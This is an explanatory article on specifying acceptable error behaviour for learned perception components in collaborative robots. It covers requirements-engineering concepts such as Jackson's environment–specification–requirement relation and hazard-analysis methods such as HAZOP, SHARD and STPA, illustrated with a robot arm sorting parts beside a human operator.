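# Specifying acceptable behaviour for learned components in robots that work with people

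## What makes acceptable behaviour hard to define

Collaborative robots are industrial robots that share a workspace with a person. Some depend on a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicitly written rules. Examples are a camera-based detector that finds the person's hands and a classifier that recognises the parts on a belt. Every learned component makes errors, so specifying acceptable behaviour means writing down which errors are tolerable, in which situations and how often, precisely enough that someone else can check the result. This work draws on requirements engineering (establishing what a system must do), safety engineering and machine learning, fields that sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

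*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration robot that illustrates most of the difficulty. In the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia Research, a robotic arm and a human operator sort objects together on a conveyor belt. A learned component classifies the objects by shape and colour, and it keeps learning from the operator's gestures as they work. This makes the robot flexible, but it may also leave the classifier inaccurate, in which case the arm may move unexpectedly and injure the operator.

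In the same article's second set-up, a neural network detects the operator's hands in camera images and sends its output to the controller that brakes the arm. The following example simplifies that set-up and uses invented numbers. An arm sorts parts on a belt beside a person. A camera above the belt takes 10 frames a second, and for each frame a hand detector outputs either "hand" or "no hand" for the area within the arm's reach. The controller, which is conventional software, stops the arm on "hand" and lets it move on "no hand". A miss is a frame that contains a hand but gets the output "no hand", and a false alarm is a frame without a hand that gets the output "hand". The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour and could make one of these errors on each.

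### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for how a small defect becomes an accident. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets it out. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure, because redundancy catches them, the system never uses the incorrect part of its state, or it overwrites that part in time.

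The definitions apply at every level, since the components of a system are systems too. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it.

Suppose that nearly all the detector's training images show bare hands. This fault stays dormant as long as the operator works without gloves. When a gloved hand reaches over the belt, the network's internal score for "hand" comes out too low, which is an error inside the detector. The detector then fails by outputting "no hand". The arm as a whole has not yet failed, but it now has a fault, and the controller's record of the workspace is wrong. Unless the hand withdraws before the arm swings round, the arm strikes it and the whole system fails.

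Machine learning muddies these terms a little. In learning theory "error" can mean the distance between the function that training produced and the one the developers wanted. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, resorted to footnotes to mark where that meaning applied. For a robot cell a plainer unit will do. A component error is an output of the learned component that differs from the correct one, whether or not harm follows. (In the strict vocabulary of 2004 it is a failure of the component.)

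One of the 2004 taxonomy's definitions of dependability is the ability to avoid service failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Under the taxonomy, a specification should state the acceptable frequencies and severities for given classes of fault and a given environment of use. But these limits apply to failures of the system, at the boundary where people deal with it. An engineer who wants a limit for the hand detector has to work backwards from the system's limit, which is awkward with a learned component for three reasons.

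### Examples in place of a rule

For most software, someone can state the correct output, at least in principle, and test the program against that statement. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes an audio file. The description of the first can refer to the relevant part of the tax code, while the description of the second gives its purpose without defining when a transcript is correct or good enough. According to Kästner, developers use machine learning precisely because they do not know how to write down functions like the second.

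Delseny and colleagues discuss a pedestrian detector, a case closer to robots. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If the specification's writer uses "person" instead, the dictionary gives "human", which is no clearer. Each term is replaced by another that is supposedly more basic, and the process never settles. They concede that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It is more serious here because the concept of a human is so far removed from the image data the system receives.

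The training set fills the gap. Delseny and colleagues argue that data may in some cases be the only way to specify the intended function, and they conclude that the dataset must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. An omission from the data is then an omission from the specification, and nobody reading the written requirements would notice it. The gloves in the example above are a real instance. *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that most datasets for hand segmentation (marking which pixels of an image belong to a hand) feature bare hands, whereas industrial operators typically wear gloves, which change how a hand looks. A developer who trains on such data has in effect specified a detector for bare hands, even if the written requirements cover gloved ones.

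*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) discusses the idea that the model itself is a specification derived from data, and points out that the learned behaviour can then be wrong even if the learning algorithm works as its programmers intended. A search for a programming mistake may therefore find nothing. The demonstration arm in the ARENA laboratory also keeps receiving examples during operation. If the examples are the specification, then the specification changes while the operator is standing next to the arm.

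Kästner is not very concerned about this difficulty, since comprehensive formal specifications are also rare in ordinary software and engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. A learned component may be just another unreliable part. This argument seems right but incomplete, because a designer who plans around an unreliable part needs to know how unreliable it is and how it fails.

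### Errors that everyone expects

The simplest criterion would be that the detector must make no errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains, for aircraft systems, why a learned model will seldom meet it. Let *g* be the true function from inputs to correct outputs, and *f* the function that training produced. The model is correct if *f* and *g* agree on every possible input. But *g* is usually unknown, and the training data are a limited sample of the inputs, so *f* may give wrong outputs on some inputs that were not in the sample. Pai then defines the model's probability of failure as

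$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where *X* is the set of possible inputs, *y* is the correct output for input *x*, the indicator **1** equals 1 when the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the last factor is the probability that *x* occurs. In words: go through all the inputs, pick out those the model gets wrong, and add up how often they come along.

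A model that no longer learns gives the same output for the same input every time, so the probability in this formula comes from which inputs turn up. If the detector misses a motionless gloved hand in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical frame too, so misses should tend to come in runs. The probability also depends on the workplace. If the robot arm is moved to a hall where everyone wears gloves, the probability changes even though the model has not.

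Measured error rates for current hand detectors are well above zero. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) reports tests of two detectors in a system that lets an operator steer a robot arm with hand movements. In a pick-and-place recording of 503 frames, MediaPipe found no hand in 17.1% of frames and mistook the right hand for the left in another 5.6%. In a separate recording of 347 frames, it found no hand in 37.2%, and the other detector, WiLoR, found none in 32.3%. These figures do not carry over to a safety function, because the camera looked from the operator's own viewpoint, where the hand often hides part of itself. A fixed camera above a belt should do better. But even a detector with one error in 10,000 frames would make between three and four errors an hour at 10 frames a second.

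A requirement that only forbids missed hands is useless, because a detector that always outputs "hand" satisfies it and the arm never moves. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Someone has to choose the threshold, which requires judging how bad each kind of error is.

Established practice in aviation gives little help here. Pai describes how civil aircraft developers allocate permitted probabilities of failure to hardware but not to software. For software, they follow a rigorous process of finding and correcting mistakes, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. A learned component does not fit either treatment well, because it is software but its developers expect some wrong outputs even after they have done everything properly.

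### One error in different situations

Agreeing on an accuracy rate, such as 99% or 99.9%, may not be enough to define acceptable behaviour, although data scientists do work this way. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, and one regarded predictive power as a functional requirement, that is, part of what the system must do. Another warned that if 10% of the entries in a dataset are faulty, a program that declares every entry sound is 90% accurate but finds none of the faulty ones.

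The same effect occurs with the sorting arm. Suppose a hand is within reach of the arm in 5% of frames, which is 1,800 frames an hour. A detector that always outputs "no hand" is 95% accurate and never stops the arm. Two detectors that are both 99% accurate each get 360 frames an hour wrong. If one makes only false alarms and the other only misses, the first stops the arm unnecessarily for a total of 36 seconds an hour, while the second overlooks a hand in one of every five frames that contain one.

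Counting misses and false alarms separately fixes this defect but is not enough, because two misses can differ as much as a miss and a false alarm. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres between frames. One missed frame delays the stop by a tenth of a second, while ten in a row delay it by a full second, in which time the hand moves a metre. Either delay may be harmless if the arm is at the far end of the belt, and even the short one may matter if the gripper is just above the hand. Pai's formula weights each wrong output by how often the input occurs, not by what happens next. That depends partly on where the arm is and how fast it is moving, which the component's error rate does not include.

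*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) provides similar evidence from a probabilistic model of an automated car. It assigns the same probability of perception failure, such as one in a thousand, to different driving states. At high speed, the failures reduce safety more on open stretches than at intersections, while at low speed they reduce it more at intersections. The locations therefore cannot be ranked by how much failures reduce safety there without also specifying the speed. This result comes from a model, not accident records, but it is hard to see how a single accuracy figure could reproduce it.

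*EPSM* (2025), also on driving, points out that perception systems that score high on the usual measures can still make misdetections that lead to severe accidents. In a dataset of accident scenarios, its proposed safety score identified critical errors that the conventional scores missed. The kind of error also affects how people judge such systems. In the experiments of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave lower ratings to a detector that missed people than to one that raised false alarms. These ratings measure opinion rather than danger, but a specification that people find unacceptable will not last long.

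The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, records a consensus that the harm an unsafe action does depends on the setting. The same action can be a nuisance in one place and a disaster in another, and the report gives the example of a robot spilling water in a laboratory or in the home of someone who needs assistance. A specification therefore needs more than a number. Villamizar and colleagues cite a proposal by the requirements researcher Berry that a specification should include the measures, their acceptable values, and the information about the context that justifies those values.

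### The gap as engineers saw it in 2021

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) recall that engineers of safety-critical electronics traditionally considered mainly random hardware failures and design faults. These engineers worked out how each component could fail, then traced the faults through the system to the hazardous action. The first step is less reliable when components are learned and operate in open surroundings. Rueß and Burton describe "semantic gaps" between the function people intend and the function they manage to specify, and argue that these gaps leave the criteria for acceptable safety insufficiently defined.

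Adigun and colleagues had described the problem more narrowly the year before, under the heading of acceptable behaviour: "We still miss systematic approaches able to associate ML misbehavior to system-level faults." Their wording is slightly loose, because under the 2004 definitions a component's misbehaviour is already a fault in the system around it. Engineers lacked a systematic way to tell which of these faults would become failures of the whole system. They could not find the answer in the standards for industrial and collaborative robots, which at the time did not specifically describe how to deal with machine learning.

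According to the article, engineers also have to specify the shared phenomena of a human-robot collaboration in order to assure it, and any such method would need this specification. Shared phenomena are events and states that belong to both the environment and the machine, and that one of them controls. In the sorting cell, the operator controls when a hand enters the camera's view, and the machine controls whether the arm moves. A miss does harm only through some combination of the two, as in one of the group's simulated runs, where a hand close to the arm was partly out of the camera's view. Setting a limit on misses therefore requires describing those combinations and what engineers may assume about the operator.

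Later work partly closes the gap for particular systems. Pai derives a tolerable miss rate for an aircraft's sign detector from a safety target. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses bounds on a perception component's output to prove properties of the whole system, such as that a car stays in its lane. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) links hazards to design constraints for a modelled clinical robot. None offers a general method for robots that work beside people, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that developers usually test collaborative robots in simplified conditions, which leaves their robustness to noisy sensing and unpredictable human movement unverified.

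## Listing what the person and the robot's software share

Adigun and colleagues want engineers to specify shared phenomena, a concept from an older account of what a requirement is. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) starts from systems whose hardware works and whose software satisfies its specification, but which still produce results nobody intended. He attributes these failures to mistakes in the requirements, many of them about the world in which the computer operates. He developed the account with Pamela Zave, who writes that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

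In this account, the machine is the computer and the software that the developers write for it. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge the machine's effects. The robot arm therefore belongs to the environment, along with the operator, the belt and the lamps.

### Jackson's lift

Some events and states are private to either the environment or the machine, and others are shared. A passenger giving up on a lift and walking away is a private event of the environment, and the position of a disk drive's heads is a private state of the machine. The software switching on the lift motor is a shared event, because it happens in both the machine and the motor switch, even if the programmer and the switch manufacturer name it differently. The machine controls the motor switch, while the environment controls the sensor that turns on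 as the car approaches a floor.

The customer wants the lift car to stop at a floor. The car's position is not shared with the software, so the software can affect it only by relying on facts about the lift, several of which Jackson lists. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor being switched on upward. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. After the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches. The software therefore switches the motor on, waits for the sensor to come on and switches the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, and it stops 0.25 inches below it.

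Two kinds of statement are at work here. The requirement R is a wish: a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to make true. The environment assumption E is a statement of fact, which holds whatever the machine does. From these the engineer derives the specification S, a wish that mentions only shared phenomena. Each part of S has to reduce to one of two forms: whenever some condition holds, cause an event within a given time, or whenever it holds, do not permit the event. The condition may depend only on the past history of shared phenomena, and the event must be one that the machine controls. The three statements should then satisfy

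$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not the implication "if E and S, then R". Suppose the engineer forgets to write down that the car coasts for 8 inches. The implication is still true of this lift, because the real car still coasts for 8 inches. But since the documents don't include that fact, the implication is one more assertion about lifts that someone would have to check against the equipment. The entailment fails until the engineer adds the fact to E. Once the entailment holds, a reviewer can check the reasoning at a desk and then check E against the real lift, one fact at a time.

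For some requirements, no S exists. Suppose the customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out before reaching that floor. This requirement is easy to state, but a conventional lift cannot identify who pressed a button or who got out, and software cannot make up for that. The customer has to change the equipment or drop the requirement.

### The sorting arm's phenomena

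The table applies the same analysis to the sorting cell. It treats the camera and arm as given equipment and, for now, the hand detector as part of the software. It also adds a stop button for comparison.

| Phenomenon | Private or shared | Controlled by whom | How the machine learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand is near the gripper | Private to the environment | Operator | Only by inference from pixel values |
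| The operator is about to reach over the belt | Private to the environment | Operator | Not at all with this camera |
| Brightness of the light on the belt | Private to the environment | Lamps and daylight | Only through its effect on pixel values |
| The arm is moving | Private to the environment | Motors and brakes, following commands | From the measured joint angles |
| Pixel values of a frame | Shared | Environment | Reads them 10 times a second |
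| Measured joint angles | Shared | Environment (the arm's sensors) | Reads them |
| The operator presses the stop button | Shared | Operator | Reads an electrical contact |
| Stop command to the arm | Shared | Machine | Issues it |
| "Hand detected" | Private to the machine | Machine | Computes it from pixel values |

When a person's hand enters the camera's view, the software strictly takes part only in the resulting change of pixel values. Pressing the stop button, however, is an event that the person and the software share. Jackson remarks of computer keyboards that people may argue about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone hit a key, because the manufacturer designed the circuit to settle that question. The same is true of a stop button, but hands are not designed to give a camera such a definite signal.

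In the cell, the operator's intention to reach corresponds to the departing passenger. No specification for this equipment can satisfy a requirement that the arm slow down before the operator begins to reach, because the camera covers only the area above the belt.

A more modest requirement R might be that the arm is at rest within half a second of a hand coming within its reach. Suppose E contains these invented facts: the camera delivers a frame every 0.1 seconds, every frame taken while a hand is within reach shows that hand, and the arm halts within 0.3 seconds of a stop command. Let S be the condition that the software issues the stop command within 0.1 seconds of receiving a frame that shows a hand. At worst, the hand arrives just after a frame is taken, and the delays add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 seconds. So R follows from E and S, as it did for the lift.

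### The link from pixels to hand

The phrase "a frame that shows a hand" is a problem because the machine must be able to evaluate every condition in S from shared phenomena. It can evaluate "the sensor is on", which refers to a single bit. For it to evaluate "shows a hand", someone would have to specify which arrays of pixel values show a hand, and nobody knows how to write that down. Training instead produces a function that scores some arrays above the threshold, and the software stops the arm when the score is that high. R follows only if we also assume that the score is above the threshold whenever a hand is within reach. This assumption is an uncertain inference from pixels to the world, appears in no document, and is sometimes false.

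Jackson gives a closely matching example from stock-keeping, although it involves no learning. Software calculates a warehouse's expected stock from recorded deliveries and withdrawals, while someone finds the actual stock by counting. Treating the two as equal makes a claim about the world, that nothing leaves the warehouse by theft or evaporation. "Hand detected" corresponds to the expected stock, and "the hand is near the gripper" to the actual stock. The warehouse claim may well be true, but everyone involved expects the equivalent claim for the detector to fail now and then.

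In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the same relation, with D in place of E, to a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They write that S is often underspecified in such systems because the behaviour comes from data, and that the assumptions about the environment are often implicit too.

Adding an error rate to E does not make the deduction valid. If the detector finds the hand in 999 of 1,000 frames, it does not follow that the arm is always at rest within half a second. A strict bound would work better. If the detector never misses more than three frames in a row, the arm is at rest within 0.8 seconds. But it is hard to see how anyone could be certain that a learned component will never exceed such a bound. A requirement that allows for some failures needs a probabilistic argument. Van Lamsweerde comments in *From Worlds to Machines*, a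 review of Jackson's work, that such requirements make the reasoning much more complicated and that engineers had little support for it when he wrote.

### Inside or outside the machine

So far the detector has been part of the machine. This fits Jackson's distinction between what developers construct and what they find already there, since a team that collects images, trains a network and sets its threshold has constructed the detector. Bennaceur and colleagues also count training data, learned models, decision thresholds and control logic as parts of S. A miss then violates S, and the developers are responsible for it. The drawback is that they have agreed to a specification they know they will violate. If the detector misses even one hand, S is false, and an entailment with a false premise does not guarantee its conclusion.

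The other option is to treat the detector as a sensor that comes with the camera. Its outputs "hand" and "no hand" then become shared phenomena that the environment controls. S shrinks to the rule that the software must issue the stop command within 0.1 seconds of receiving "hand", which a programmer can implement and test thoroughly. The detector's errors move to E, where they play the same role as the 8.25 inches in the lift example. This suits a company that buys a finished detector and cannot retrain it. Jackson allows for such differences of viewpoint. He points out that for the developers of an operating system's kernel, the environment includes the other programs on the same computer. Engineers can also move the boundary during a project. Van Lamsweerde suggests including sensors in the machine at first and narrowing the machine to the software later.

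But E is supposed to hold whatever the machine does, and how often a detector misses the hand depends partly on where the software sends the arm, because the arm can block the camera's view. An assumption about the detector would have to cover every arm position the software may choose. In the ARENA laboratory's demonstration, the learned component also changes during operation, which makes it even odder to treat its accuracy as given.

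People may also fail to check an assumption because it looks like a fact. Van Lamsweerde recalls a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 was landing in the rain at Warsaw. The cause may have been an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. This is false when the tyres slide on a film of water. The assumption that a detector outputs "hand" if and only if a hand is within reach has the same form and fails far more often.

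A team that builds its own detector does best to use both boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary includes the detector in the machine, so the team is responsible for everything from the pixels to the stop command. The inner boundary separates the detector from the controller. These two components have their own specifications, and the controller's programmers treat the detector as part of their environment. Bennaceur and colleagues' model of a pedestrian crossing has roughly this structure. The perception component is responsible for detecting the crossing and the braking component for braking when there is one, while the crossing's visibility is an assumption about the environment.

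This arrangement also helps separate misses caused by a false assumption from those caused by a faulty detector. If the gripper hides a hand completely, no detector could find the hand in that frame. The assumption that every frame shows the hand is then false, and the remedy is a second camera or a different layout. If the detector misses a gloved hand in plain view, it violates its specification. Bennaceur and colleagues draw a similar distinction between bad weather, which undermines the assumption that the pedestrian is visible, and a child who looks small in the image but whom the detector should still have found. Some misses are hard to classify. When only two fingertips show beside the gripper, nobody can say in advance whether the pixels contain enough information, because that depends on how good a detector can be.

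### What counts as a hand

All of these statements use the word "hand" as though its meaning were obvious. Jackson asks engineers to write a designation for every basic term. A designation is an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. In his example, the rule "*x* is the mother of *y*" leaves open whether stepmothers count, and "natural mother" is unclear in cases of surrogacy, so he settles on "genetic mother". A rule need only be good enough for the system's purpose and lifetime, so "*b* is a bird" will do for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution.

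A missing designation can lead to serious mistakes. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. An engineer who reads "hand detected" in the robot's log as a fact about the operator makes the same mistake.

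A first designation for the sorting cell might be that a hand is within reach when any part of it, from fingertip to wrist, is inside the area that the gripper can sweep. This covers hidden hands, because it refers to the workspace, not the image. Other cases need a decision. The empty tip of a loose glove may be within reach while the finger is not. If the gripper hits a part that the operator is holding, the blow reaches the fingers, so it may be safer to count the part as hand. The rule stops at the wrist, so an operator who leans a forearm across the belt has no hand within reach, and the designation is too narrow unless R concerns hands alone.

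The people who label the training images have to apply the same rule, or the network will learn a different one. Sharma, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe such a rule in *The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly*. They filmed people and a robot arm assembling things in a glovebox, a sealed chamber with built-in gloves. Annotators marked each hand from the tip to the wrist and estimated where the wrist was when a glove covered it. In one task the participants stacked wooden blocks, chosen partly because they resemble fingers in shape, size and colour. Two annotators labelled every image. Their outlines overlapped by 95.7% on average (the area they shared, divided by the total area they covered together), and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.916, where 1 is perfect.

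These figures are high, but the annotators were four of the researchers, and they refined rough outlines from a segmentation model, which probably made their answers more alike. Agreement also doesn't show that a rule suits its purpose, since two annotators who both stop their outlines at the wrist will agree perfectly about a picture of a forearm.

Commercial labelling is less orderly, at least for cars. In *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), interviewed experts from companies and research institutes described uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators also differed in how they interpreted an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. One quality expert thought that unambiguous instructions were impossible because images are inherently ambiguous. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System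 Development*, from the same group (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), lists 18 recurring kinds of labelling error. One is that annotators do not know what the labels are for, and a machine learning expert reported that annotators say they would do better if they knew.

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a template that gives the purpose of each rule along with when it applies, in what setting, and what the annotator must do. For a partly hidden pedestrian, the annotator draws a box around the estimated full body, including the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point of contact with the ground. For a reflection in a shop window, the annotator draws nothing, because reflections lead to false braking. In the sorting cell, a rule of this kind might be that when a hand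 holds a part, the annotator labels the two together, because a blow to the part reaches the fingers. Peng and colleagues have matched their template against the 18 kinds of error but have not yet measured whether it reduces them in practice.

Training data from elsewhere come with their own designation of a hand. Of the four training datasets that *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation* compares, only the glovebox images include gloved hands. *GlovEgo-HOI* (2026) describes a newer industrial dataset that includes gloves. Half of the hands in its computer-generated part are tinted yellow to represent gloves, while an image-generating model added realistic work gloves to its real photographs. A detector trained only on the tinted hands would have no examples of gloves in other colours or gloves that change the shape of the hand.

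No rule will settle every case, and Jackson concludes from this that the claim that a system satisfies its requirements cannot be more accurate than the match between its terms and the world. If two careful annotators disagree about one frame in 200, a test against their labels can hardly establish a miss rate of one in 10,000.

### Habits that change after installation

Jackson requires E to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation. Installing a system nearly always changes its surroundings, so an engineer who watches operators at work before the robot arrives must still predict how they will behave afterwards. Jackson names traffic patterns and human habits and skills as notoriously hard to predict, and if the prediction is wrong, E is false. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course notes on the framework, is less strict. It defines a factual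 statement as describing the environment "without or in spite of the machine", which seems to invite engineers to rely on what they observe beforehand.

In the sorting cell, this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. In the first week, the operator may pull back whenever the arm swings round. After a month in which the arm has always stopped in time, the operator may leave a hand on the belt and rely on the arm to stop. Suppose hands are now within reach in 20% of frames instead of 5%, and the detector still misses one in every 1,000 frames that contain a hand. The misses rise from 1.8 an hour to 7.2, even though the software hasn't changed. Adigun and colleagues expect that the conditions under which the learned component works may also shift as people come to rely on its decisions.

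In van Lamsweerde's terms, "The operator withdraws the hand when the arm starts to move" is an expectation, an assumption that prescribes a person's behaviour and that the machine cannot enforce. Making it true may require written procedures and, presumably, training. Formal models of people can make such a statement precise, but someone still has to return to the cell after a few months to check whether operators behave that way.

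## Finding hazards and tracing component errors to them

The sorting cell's safety depends on its assumptions and specification. In a hazard analysis, engineers look for ways that failures in these could hurt someone, ideally before anyone builds the robot. A hazard is a state or event of the whole system that can lead to harm. In the sorting cell, the main hazard is that the arm moves while a hand is too close for it to stop in time. A missed frame is a component error that may never lead to this hazard, so the engineers have to find out when it does.

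Engineers have two main ways to search for hazards. One is to go through the steps of a task, or the data that components exchange, and ask how each might deviate from the plan. The other is to ask which actions by a program or a person would be unsafe, in which circumstances, and what might cause those actions.

### Guide words

The best-known method for finding deviations is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A team combines each parameter of a plant with guide words from a list. For example, "temperature" with "more" gives too high a temperature, and "flow" with "reverse" gives backward flow. The team writes down the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation.

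A robot that works with a person has no obvious list of parameters. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes the parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and systems. In one example, a robotic walking frame helps elderly patients to stand up. The description of this operation lists nine conditions that must hold before, during or after it, such as that the robot is in front of the patient and that the patient holds both handles. Combining each condition with six guide words gives 54 possible deviations. For example, applying the guide word "no" to "the robot is in front of the patient" gives a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is badly placed. The patient may then fall.

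Several of these conditions are environment assumptions, and HAZOP-UML requires the analyst to consider how each one could fail. In the sorting cell, one assumption is that the operator withdraws the hand when the arm starts to move. Applying the guide word "late" to this assumption gives the case of an operator who withdraws the hand late, having come to rely on the arm to stop.

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a variant of HAZOP for the flow of information in computer-based systems. It has five guide words:

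- omission: the service never arrives
- commission: it arrives when nothing calls for it
- early: it arrives too soon
- late: it arrives too late
- value: it arrives with the wrong content

Suppose the service is the message "hand" from the detector to the controller. An omission is a missed hand, a commission is a false alarm, and a late message is one that arrives after the arm should have begun to brake. "Early" means little for this message, but an early "no hand" message could let the arm move again before the hand has left.

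### Unsafe control actions

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted it to AI systems. The analyst first names the outcomes people want to avoid, called losses, and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the process's current state.

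Next the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A full description has five parts: the source, the type of action or inaction, the control action, the context, and the hazard it leads to. In the sorting cell, the controller (source) does not issue (type) the stop command (control action) while a hand is close to the moving gripper (context), so the arm may strike the hand (hazard). Finally the analyst works out scenarios that would explain the unsafe control action. Here the controller's process model is the detector's last output, so the model is wrong whenever the detector misses a hand.

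Other scenarios involve no component error. Suppose the arm has stopped for a hand, the hand withdraws, and the detector correctly outputs "no hand". The operator sees the arm standing still, assumes it will stay still, and reaches in again just as the controller restarts it. The arm may hit the hand before it stops. Every component has met its specification and the arm has stopped within the required half second, so the fault is in the requirement. An analyst who only applied guide words to the detector's output would probably miss this case, because the output is correct. STPA, by contrast, also treats the operator as a controller whose process model can be wrong.

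HAZOP's guide words suit a design whose steps and messages are already documented, when the team wants to cover every one. STPA suits tasks in which people and software pass control back and forth. Both methods are laborious. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* rates HAZOP-UML as highly relevant to such work but demanding in practice because it requires drawing UML models. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. The two methods overlap only partly, and teams working on robots that touch people have used them together.

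### A dressing robot and a mammography robot

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) analysed a two-armed robot that helps people put on jackets, surgical gowns and shoes. They applied SHARD to a flow chart of the robot's steps and used STPA for the user's errors. They report 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. The figure of 105 overstates the hazards from robot errors, because it counts every combination of step and guide word in their register, including the nearly one third that they marked as inapplicable or harmless.

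The more serious user-related hazards included collisions and pulling when the user loses balance or gets tangled in the garment, people blocking the robot's path, and sudden movements or changes of mind. The article also warns that an emergency stop, which safety rules for robots often recommend, could hurt someone who is halfway into a jacket or leaning on the robot for balance. The hazard analysis for such a robot therefore needs to examine the assumption that it should stop when in doubt.

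A second researcher then reviewed what the two methods had missed. The methods had not fully covered the timing of joint actions, errors by relatives or pets nearby, or long-term effects such as a user becoming dependent on the help. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest a new guide word, "periodically", for harm that builds up through repetition. Their analysis has since yielded 146 written requirements, which Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues translated into a formal notation in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026).

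*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* applies the same two methods to MammoBot, a robot whose two arms hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. A thermal camera system estimates the patient's posture. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts applied SHARD to 18 steps and decisions in the procedure. They applied STPA only to the radiographer's and patient's actions, and found 35 unsafe actions and seven common errors, such as trusting the automation too much.

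The team concluded that many hazards come from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, not from failed components. How they divided the work probably contributed to this, because an STPA restricted to human actions can only find unsafe human actions. Their SHARD table also gives the highest hazard level to many technical faults. Still, the conclusion led to concrete requirements, including one that keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. The analysis used a model of the procedure, not a robot in clinical use, so nobody yet knows how well these requirements work.

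The most useful entries for a learned component concern the posture estimate. The MammoBot team rated a missing or late estimate as an annoyance, because the arms wait for it, and a wrong estimate as a high hazard, because the arms move according to it. The analysis of the dressing robot gave the same ratings for pose detection.

In the sorting cell, a missed hand is dangerous because the controller lets the arm move unless the detector finds a hand. The danger of a missing detection therefore depends on what the controller does without one. A designer can make the controller stop the arm whenever no output arrives, which covers a crashed program or an unplugged camera. This doesn't help when the detector outputs "no hand" for a gloved hand, because the controller receives a valid output and lets the arm move.

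### From the robot down to the training data

To find out why the detector missed the glove, the analyst has to look at how the developers built it. Qi and colleagues extend HAZOP for this purpose with a method called HILLS, which applies guide words separately at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the model. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by running an object-detection network on camera images.

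At system level, the guide word "no" applied to the camera's data means that the vehicle takes no action, drifts in the current and follows an erratic path. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At development level, "wrong" applied to labelling means incorrect labels and hence low accuracy. HILLS classes this as a latent hazard because a bad label cannot hurt anyone until a system acts on the model's output. Inside the model, the analysis covers groups of network layers. HILLS also adds guide words, including "incomplete" for data values and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

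The development level seems the most useful of the three for the sorting cell. Applying "incomplete" to data collection leads an analyst to ask which hands the training images leave out, and an obvious finding would be that they show only bare hands. The analyst would ask this even if nobody had yet seen the detector fail.

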